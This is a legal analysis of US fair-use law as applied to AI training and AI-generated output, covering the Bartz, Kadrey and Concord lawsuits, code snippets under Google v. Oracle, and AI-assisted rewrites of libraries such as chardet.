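The next case went to Judge William Alsup, who had presided over both trials in *Google v. Oracle*. In June 2025 he decided whether Anthropic had infringed authors' copyrights by using their books to develop Claude, its family of large language models.

Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. It kept the files in a central library and trained models on selections from it. Alsup ruled on these uses separately, and the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) summarises his rulings. He found that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning purchased copies, since it only replaced paper with a file. He found that building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not fair use.

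In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge Alsup called training "spectacularly" transformative. He compared a model that learns from books in order to write something different to a reader who wants to become a writer. He also found it reasonable for Anthropic to copy whole books, because training requires an enormous volume of text.

Judge Alsup applied a looser standard of need to Anthropic than Google had to meet. Anthropic needed a great deal of good writing, but it could have left out any one author's book without a noticeable difference. He was stricter about the pirated copies, and doubted that any company could show it was reasonably necessary to download a stolen book it could have bought.

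Output played almost no part in Alsup's ruling. The authors did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy of their books, and Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to prevent this. Alsup wrote that if users had received infringing output, the authors "would have a different case", and that they could still bring it if that happened. The ruling therefore protects a company that trains on code and stops its tool from reproducing it, but offers much less protection to a company whose filter is optional or whose agent runs without one.

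On market harm, the authors argued that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing works. He also held that the authors had no right to a market in licences for training, though Bibas had decided almost the opposite four months earlier.

No appeals court reviewed any of this. Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated library, with potentially enormous statutory damages, and settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Mills reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The release covers past conduct but not claims over infringing output, so the authors can still bring the different case Alsup described.

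### Kadrey: fifty words

Two days after *Bartz*, another judge in the same San Francisco courthouse reached the same result for very different reasons. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training but said this did not mean that Meta's conduct was lawful. The authors, he said, had made the wrong arguments and failed to produce evidence for the right one.

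Chhabria considered three kinds of market harm. The first was that Llama could reproduce the books. Experts using prompts designed to extract memorized text got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books, and Chhabria held on that evidence that nobody would read Llama's output in place of the books. The second was the loss of licence fees for training. He rejected this as circular, since an owner can't claim a fee for a use that the law may allow for free. The third was dilution, in which a model trained on novels produces large numbers of cheap novels that may crowd out the originals without copying their text. He thought that theory could win in many cases, but the plaintiffs had barely raised it.

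Judge Chhabria openly disagreed with Judge Alsup on market dilution. He thought teaching children to write was nothing like a product that lets one person generate an endless stream of competing works. The law firm Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is* describes his opinion as a roadmap for other authors.

The finding about 50 words concerns only those plaintiffs' books and should not be extended to other works. One of the Llama models had memorized effectively all of *1984*. If Orwell's estate had been a plaintiff, with an expert who knew where to look, Chhabria would have had different evidence before him. The same caution applies to code, where the people likely to sue are the owners of the few projects that a model has memorized.

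Fifty words is also a good deal of code, about five lines by Ziegler's count at GitHub, and could be a complete working routine. Chhabria had no reason to consider this, because readers want the whole book and would not buy a fifty-word passage instead.

*Google v. Oracle* plays a modest part in both California rulings, but Chhabria addressed it on two important points. Meta argued that, like the companies in the software cases, it had used the books only for their functional elements, because training extracts statistics about language. Chhabria rejected the analogy because those statistics concern word choice, word order and syntax, which are how writers express themselves. *Google v. Oracle* did help Meta on the issue of its pirated downloads. Chhabria noted Breyer's scepticism that bad faith has any role in fair use, and he did not let the source of the copies defeat the defence.

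His answer about functional elements would be partly different for a coding model. Such a model learns how a language works and how to call a library, which is the kind of knowledge Breyer thought Java programmers should be free to use. It also learns how particular people chose to write particular routines. A judge would have to decide which of these the company wanted the model to learn, and an output that repeats a whole routine would make it harder for the company to argue that it wanted only the first.

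A separate claim, that Meta had distributed books while downloading them through file-sharing software, stayed in the case after the ruling. A losing plaintiff normally has to wait until all claims are resolved before appealing.

### The Copyright Office on training

The U.S. Copyright Office had published its own view of training in May 2025, in a pre-publication report issued six weeks before *Bartz*. The report has no legal force, and courts may follow it only as far as it persuades them. (The White House dismissed the head of the Office the day after it appeared, which did not make its status any clearer.)

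The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not. It considered fair use least likely when companies make commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce expressive content that competes with those works, especially if they obtained the works illegally. It accepted dilution as a form of market harm, a view that Judge Chhabria shared and Judge Alsup rejected.

It thought that using factual or functional works, such as computer code, was more likely to be fair than using novels or music, which is a general form of *Google v. Oracle*'s reasoning on the second factor. It also treated output as evidence about training, because the copying of whole works weighs less heavily against a company that has effective guardrails to stop its model from reproducing protected material. A company that lets its tool reproduce code therefore weakens its case on training, even if the owner of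 that code never sues.

### Concord: the first case about output

The music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic is the most advanced American case in which a court has to decide whether a model's repetition of text is fair use. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued over the lyrics of 499 songs. Music Business Worldwide's *Court rules Anthropic's use of copyrighted books to train AI is fair* (2025) explained that *Bartz* might not help Anthropic in this case because the publishers say Claude generates "identical or nearly identical copies" of their lyrics.

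In March 2026 the music publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had directly infringed in training and in output, and that neither use was fair. *Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) describes fair use as the core issue in the case. Anthropic filed its own motion in April. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic says that it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, that this was fair use, and that users cause any lyrics to appear in the output.

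The publishers' best reply is that Anthropic has undermined its own defence by saying that it has no particular need for their lyrics. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports their argument that this admission defeats the defence. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court looked for a reason to copy the particular work. Google had such a reason, but the publishers argue that a company that could have left the work out does not.

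Requiring a company to need each work individually would rule out fair use for nearly all training on large collections, because no single song or file is indispensable. But if needing a large collection is enough, each copy becomes easier to excuse as the company copies more. Judge Alsup accepted the second position for books, but it applies only to training. When Claude prints a verse for a user, the need for billions of other works doesn't justify reproducing that verse.

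At a daylong hearing on 21 October 2026, Lee seemed open to the defence for training and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics, which combine material from different songs, might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a second hearing on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

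A judge who sorts the outputs into those categories may well find some fair and others not. A mash-up can add something new, so there is at least an argument for fair use under the purpose and character factor. A verse reproduced verbatim at a user's request adds nothing to the original. A code snippet that matches its source word for word would fall in the same group as the verse, which is less likely to be found fair. No decision on the motions had been reported by early December.

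In a second lawsuit, publishers accused Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of taking the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs. On 4 November a judge dismissed those claims but let the publishers try again, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports. The order does not indicate how courts will apply fair use.

The publishers have also tried to hold Anthropic responsible for what users do. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Lee let those claims go forward in October 2025, finding it plausible that Anthropic had knowingly allowed Claude to output lyrics and profited from it. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* five months later, knowledge alone is no longer enough for contributory infringement.

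Courts in other cases have considered AI output without ruling on fair use. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan refused to dismiss authors' claims that ChatGPT's detailed summaries of their novels infringed, and expressly left fair use for later. The next month, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the rights in nine German songs, both because its models had memorized the lyrics and because ChatGPT reproduced them in answer to simple prompts. It rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for what they asked for. German law has no general fair use defence, so the court did not have to weigh anything like the four factors.

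## Applying the four factors to short snippets in AI output

Suppose an AI coding tool has reproduced a snippet word for word, and the owner sues. A defendant relying on *Google v. Oracle* would have to argue something like this:

1. Code is functional, so copyright protects it only weakly.
2. The snippet goes into a new program, so the use is transformative.
3. The copier took a tiny part of the original.
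4. The owner gives the code away, so copying it harms no market.

Each claim corresponds to a fair use factor and has some support in Justice Breyer's opinion. But Google copied an interface, and most snippets aren't interfaces.

Scholars who have addressed the question directly are fairly optimistic about short snippets. In *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), Henderson, Li and colleagues write that copyright claims are less likely to succeed when the generated code is short and serves an overall transformative purpose, as in *Google v. Oracle*. They expect the risk to grow as models move from snippets to whole codebases. In *Copyright Implications of the Use of Code Repositories* (2022), Rothchild and Rothchild, a law professor and a machine learning researcher, conclude that Copilot's output is probably either fair use for GitHub and its customers or too slight to need a defence. The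 Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, published their paper after a call for papers on Copilot, but did not endorse it. Both papers predate *Warhol* and rest partly on an account of transformative use that *Warhol* narrowed.

*Fair Learning*, an earlier article by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, mainly concerns training. Henderson and colleagues (who include Lemley) summarise it as saying that training is probably fair use when the finished model doesn't generate content, and that the analysis gets harder when it does. Lemley and Casey also suggested holding people and machines to similar standards. For verbatim snippets, this seems to count against the tool, because a programmer who memorised Tim Davis's matrix function and typed it into her employer's product would not be excused for having learned it by reading.

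### Functional code

Breyer treated programs as more functional than books or films, but he placed Java's declarations further from the core of copyright "than are most computer programs (such as the implementing code)". Most snippets contain implementing code, which he placed nearer the core.

In the U.S. Supreme Court opinion, Justice Breyer reasoned that the declarations were bound up with things nobody claimed to own: the division of computing into tasks, the idea of grouping those tasks, and the calls that programmers type. The implementing code in the body of a function has few such ties, and programmers don't have to learn it. Breyer described the creativity that goes into writing it, such as balancing a program's speed against the size of a computer's memory, which one witness had called "magic". An AI tool that reproduces someone's implementing code copies the kind of work that Breyer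 credited Google with doing for itself.

The dissent doesn't help the copier either. Justice Thomas thought Congress had rejected any categorical distinction between declaring and implementing code, and he wanted full protection for both. So the eight justices disagreed only about whether declarations deserve less protection than the rest of a program.

The copier can still reply that implementing code is functional too. Henderson and colleagues point out that copying a large segment verbatim may be lawful for code but not for a novel or song. They are right, but the strength of this argument depends on the snippet. If the task dictates nearly every line, the owner has little to protect, and merger or *scènes à faire* may defeat the claim before fair use is considered. If the author had real choices, the snippet is ordinary protected code. Breyer also noted that copyright can be "thin" where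 protected and unprotected material mix, and cited a Ninth Circuit decision under which a compilation of facts infringes another only if the two are virtually identical. Thin copyright therefore helps a defendant who rewrote the code much more than one whose tool repeated it exactly.

### A new program around an old function

Breyer wrote that Google's use of the API "seeks to create new products", and a programmer who accepts a snippet is usually creating a new product too. Rothchild and Rothchild make a similar point about Copilot. A short passage in someone's project is unlikely to replace the repository it came from. For example, an app for booking haircuts doesn't compete with Davis's mathematical software, even if it contains his function.

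A copied function does the same job in a new app as it did in the original. After *Warhol*, a defendant who uses code for the same purpose needs a reason for taking that particular code. Wanting to finish an app sooner isn't one, because any working function would do. In Albert Ziegler's study, Copilot recited specific training code only about once in 11,000 suggestions, so the tool could usually have written something else.

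Only Sun's names were useful to programmers who had already learned them, which weakens a defendant's argument that Google also had an alternative to copying. The defendant's argument is much stronger when something outside the programmer's control determines the text, such as the constants that a file format requires. Those lines are implementing code, but the reasoning of *Sega* and *Google v. Oracle* should cover them. This is an inference from those cases, since no court has applied their reasoning to AI output.

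Defendants might also cite Google Books. In 2015 the Second Circuit held that Google could scan whole books and show searchers short extracts, because the extracts helped people find books. Judge Leval counted it in Google's favour that it showed no extracts from dictionaries or cookbooks, where, as Henderson and colleagues note, a small segment is likely to satisfy the reader's need. A function is much more like a recipe than a page of a novel. Once the programmer has the 23 lines, she has no reason to visit Davis's repository, and Copilot's suggestion didn't tell her that the repository existed. Displaying the source next to the suggestion would bring a coding tool closer to Google Books, but she would still have all she wanted without visiting the repository.

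### Twenty lines out of how many?

Twenty lines are 0.02 per cent of a 100,000-line project, a twentieth of the share that Breyer attributed to Google, but 80 per cent of a 25-line package. Packages that small are common. In 2016 a developer withdrew his 11-line JavaScript package, left-pad, and broke thousands of projects that relied on it.

Justice Breyer measured the copied lines against Java. Henderson and colleagues mistakenly describe the Court as having counted them as a small percentage of the "derivative code base", meaning Google's. The difference matters because a programmer will naturally compare twenty copied lines with her own product, which may have a million. The statute requires comparing them with the copyright owner's work, which is usually smaller and which the owner may have divided into many packages.

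The Rothchilds rely partly on GitHub's figure that about 0.1 per cent of Copilot's suggestions contained verbatim training code. They concede that the figure leaves out near-copies with changed variable names, and that some of the verbatim passages might be long. More basically, the figure measures how often the tool copies, while the third factor concerns how much of one owner's work the defendant took, so GitHub couldn't answer Davis by pointing out that other users received original code.

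Breyer didn't think a small share was enough by itself. He thought the amount was acceptable because Google's purpose justified it, so a defendant with a weak purpose can't rely on the 0.4 per cent figure. But he also wrote that copying a larger amount can be fair if the material "captures little of the material's creative expression". The copier's best reply on amount is therefore that the copied code contains little creative expression, whatever the number of lines. That may be true of a short stretch of routine code.

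### Free code and paid licences

The Rothchilds argue that a court might find no established market for individual snippets to use in a project, and no likelihood that one will develop. Finding the owner and agreeing on a price would cost more than the snippet is worth.

Free code often comes with conditions that matter to its author, however, and some authors charge people who don't want to meet them. Oracle itself offers its MySQL database under the GPL and sells commercial licences to companies that would rather not publish their own code. A tool that reproduced MySQL's functions without the licence would give those companies pieces of what Oracle sells.

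One programmer reproducing one function causes Oracle no measurable loss. But courts also consider what would happen if the practice spread, and Breyer cited the leading copyright treatise on the effect of "widespread conduct of the sort engaged in by the defendant". If any company could obtain any GPL function by describing it to an AI tool, fewer would pay for a commercial licence.

A defendant can reply that most of this harm would come from code that isn't a copy. A tool that writes a fresh transpose function also reduces demand for Davis's, and Henderson and colleagues stress that the harm must come from infringement, not from competition by non-infringing work. (Judge Chhabria's dilution theory in the Meta case would count more of this harm.) Verbatim output is rare, so the harm that clearly counts is small. The market factor looks like the strongest part of the defence for a single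 snippet, but it is much weaker for agents that rebuild most of a project, as some of Anthropic's models did in the tests by Ding and colleagues.

### The tool's provider and the programmer

The Rothchilds analyze the four factors for GitHub and then say that a similar analysis would apply to the programmer. The nature of the copied code is the same for both, but the other three factors differ.

GitHub has a better claim to a new purpose, at least for training. The Rothchilds compare it to a plagiarism-detection company that kept students' papers in a database. The Fourth Circuit held in 2009 that this was fair use, because the students wrote the papers to express something and the company stored them to detect plagiarism. The comparison fits training but not verbatim output, where GitHub gives one person's function to someone else who wants a function. Verbatim output is closer to a service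 that keeps students' essays and gives them to other students who ask for help.

GitHub also has a weaker case on market harm than the programmer who copied one function once. In her case, a court has to imagine what would happen if others did the same. GitHub serves millions of programmers, so its own conduct is already widespread. On the amount taken, GitHub can argue that each user received only a few lines, but a copyright owner could add up everything the tool has reproduced from her project.

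Output can also weaken a provider's fair use defence for training, as the Copyright Office suggested. Lee (2025), a law professor, not the judge in the music publishers' case, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a model that routinely regurgitates its sources might not be fair use "even in the training" because its guardrails are insufficient.

The programmer has less at stake than GitHub but fewer arguments. GitHub can argue that its user made the copy, but she can't attribute the copying to anyone else when she ships the app. She also can't claim research or training as her purpose. In her favor, she took little, the effect on the owner's sales is negligible, and she can easily replace the function once she knows about it. Google did that with rangeCheck but still lost on the lines it had already shipped.

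### Judging Snippets A to D

In each of the table's five cases, an AI tool suggests the code to a programmer, who puts it in a commercial product and has no special reason to want that exact text. No court has ruled on fair use in any of these cases, so the results are inferences from the rulings on interfaces, rangeCheck, *Warhol* and AI training.

| Case | Is the copied code protected? | Factors that favour fair use | Likely result | Confidence |
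|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: declaration of `max` | Almost certainly not by itself | Nature, amount and market; purpose too, if compatibility is the reason | No infringement, so no need for fair use | High |
| B: rangeCheck | Thinly, if at all | Nature and market | Fair use somewhat likelier than not | Low |
| C: Quake III square root | The comments, yes; the arithmetic, doubtful | Nature and market | Too close to call | Low |
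| D: sparse-matrix transpose | Probably | Nature, weakly; market, arguably | Fair use probably fails | Moderate |
| E: a library rewritten behind its interface | The old implementation, yes; the interface, perhaps | All four, for the interface | Interface lawful; new code lawful unless it carries over old expression | High for the interface, moderate for the rest |

**Snippet A** is the easiest case. Breyer used `max` to explain the whole API, and remarked only that one might argue about the decision to call the task "max" or to place it in a class called `Math`. Thomas, who wanted to protect the declarations, made up a similar method, `MaxNum`, for his dissent. It returns the largest of three numbers, and its first line has the same form as Snippet A because Java leaves little to choose except the names. The analysis changes for eleven thousand such lines organised as Sun organised them.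 A tool that reproduced a large part of an API without a compatibility reason would have a weaker fair use defence than Google had.

A jury has already found against the copying of **Snippet B**, but a defendant today could argue, as Google didn't, that the nine lines lack protected expression and that copying them was fair. Although the purpose factor would go against her, the code is almost purely functional, and copying it is very unlikely to have cost anyone a sale. A strong case on market harm can outweigh a weak one on purpose, and a bounds check seems a good candidate. That conclusion is less certain because the jury found that copying these same lines was not trivial.

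**Snippet C** also has an ownership problem. Programmers who traced the function's history found the same trick in earlier code from other companies, so the owner of Quake III might struggle to prove that its staff originated the arithmetic. Copilot also reproduced the comments, which are clearly expressive. A programmer who types `float Q_` is asking for this function by name, but she rarely needs it, because modern processors can estimate an inverse square root with a single instruction. Printing the function in an article about the trick would very likely be fair. Shipping it in a game is harder to defend, though it would do almost no harm to a game from 1999.

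**Snippet D** is the riskiest of the four for a programmer, and a prompt of only three ordinary words produced it. Other people could write the function differently, her product would use it for the same purpose, and the copied part is 23 of the file's 28 lines. Her better argument, before reaching fair use, would be that copyright protects little of the copied code. Davis's method is well known, and any version has to count the entries and then place them. A court that filtered out everything the method requires might find only some comments and variable names left. If it found more than that, her fair use defence would depend entirely on the market factor.

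### Rewriting a library behind its interface

Short snippets are a poor match for the facts of Google v. Oracle. A much closer match is when someone tells an AI tool to rewrite a whole library but keep the names that other programs use to call it. The Python library chardet became the leading example of this in March 2026.

Chardet guesses which character set a piece of text uses. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the LGPL, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it for more than a decade. Corbet (2026) reports in *The relicensing of chardet*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, that the licence kept chardet out of Python's standard library and that Blanchard complained in 2021 that he couldn't change the licence. Blanchard later released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence, describing it as a ground-up rewrite that kept the old package name and interface. Pilgrim objected that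 Blanchard had no right to do this, because he had "ample exposure" to the old code and a "fancy code generator" gave him no additional rights.

Blanchard's account of the work appears in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026). He wrote a design document, started in an empty repository, and told Anthropic's Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. He conceded that this wasn't a traditional clean room because he knew the old code well. Willison, a programmer who leans towards thinking the rewrite is legitimate, found that Claude had looked at one old file, a list of character sets and their properties. Claude's training data also very likely included chardet.

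*Google v. Oracle* readily covers the names that Blanchard deliberately kept in chardet 7.0.0. Existing programs call chardet through those names, so they still work with the new version. This is a stronger compatibility argument than Google had, because Google designed Android to be incompatible with Java. There are also so few names that copyright may not protect them at all.

Blanchard's case is weaker than Google's in one respect, because Breyer stressed that Google had moved Java's interface to smartphones, while the new chardet does the same job as the old one, for the same users in the same setting. However, a reader commenting on Corbet's article cited release notes claiming that the new version runs about 30 times faster and raises accuracy on the project's tests from 88.2 to 98.1 per cent. A court that cared about new and better products would count this in Blanchard's favor. After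 *Warhol* the improvement alone would not be enough, but the need to keep existing programs running is the kind of justification that Sotomayor accepted for Google.

Even if copying the interface is fair use, the new implementing code could still copy the old code. Blanchard compared releases using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that turns each program into a sequence of symbols, ignoring names and comments, and measures how much of it lies in runs that both programs share. He reported a maximum similarity of 1.29 per cent between the new release and the previous one, whereas the older versions he compared were often 80 to 93 per cent alike.

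In court, a low similarity score may be weak evidence that code was written independently. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, gave coding agents six copyleft Python projects and asked them to rewrite each one with the original in the same folder, so no rewrite could be independent. In one part of the study, three agents each rewrote every project from scratch three times. Of the 54 results, 42 scored below 25 per cent and six below 5 per cent. Scores also varied widely when the same agent repeated the same task. In 7 of 18 combinations of project and agent, the three attempts fell on both sides of 25 per cent.

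The researchers looked for better signs of copying and didn't find any. The rewrites kept about half of the originals' external imports and of their distinctive details, such as unusual strings and settings, which is far more than unrelated projects shared. But independent versions that the researchers wrote for the same tasks often shared as much, so even distinctive details may come from the task rather than from copying.

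Blanchard's score of 1.29 per cent can't prove that his version is independent, but it may still help him, because a copyright claim requires more than having seen the old code. Protected expression must also survive in the new code, and a very low score is good evidence that little of the text did. Unrelated rewrites in the study scored as high as 10.5 per cent against each other. An agent working in an empty folder can still recite code from memory, as Ding and colleagues found, but a score that low suggests that Claude didn't.

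Two programs can share structure without sharing text. Corbet gives the example of translating chardet into Lisp, which would produce a very low score and, most people would agree, a derivative work. To prove something similar, an owner would have to identify the structure that survived and show that it was expression and not just a sensible way to detect a character set, which is difficult under *Altai*. Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, said that as far as he knew nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified expressive material from the old versions in the new one. The open-source lawyer Heather Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this is probably the right analysis.

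Pilgrim's claim is also limited because he ported chardet to Python from a Mozilla library, so his copyright covers only what he added. On the known facts, the rewrite therefore looks lawful, and the remaining doubt is mostly about evidence that a lawsuit might bring out. Much of the anger was about Blanchard releasing the code as the next version of chardet. Corbet and Meeker both think the shared name caused a good deal of the trouble, which Meeker treats as a matter of trademark, not copyright.

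Rewriting commercial software raises the same issues, but with less access to the source code. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a free suite for which the developer Brandon Thomas reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 to recreate seven of Adobe's creative applications. Its makers say they worked from public specifications, such as Adobe's description of the Photoshop file format, and from watching how the programs behave. It is unclear how much of the code Claude wrote. Adobe keeps the source code of its current products secret, so Claude is much less likely to have memorised it than the code of a public library. The nearest precedent for the menus and commands is *Lotus v. Borland*, where the copier won without needing fair use.

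Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) overstates the law when it argues that AI now lets anyone release any open-source code under any licence. A licence still governs whatever protected code survives a rewrite, and in Moumoula and colleagues' study an agent often produced one close rewrite and one distant rewrite from identical instructions. The claim is more persuasive as a practical matter. The initial rewrites in another part of that study took a median of 18 minutes, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) points out that most maintainers couldn't afford to sue a large vendor even if its rewrite infringed. Meeker expects cost to discourage rewriting too, because whoever rewrites a library to escape its licence has to maintain the new version and persuade other people to trust it. She thinks this is almost always more expensive than complying.
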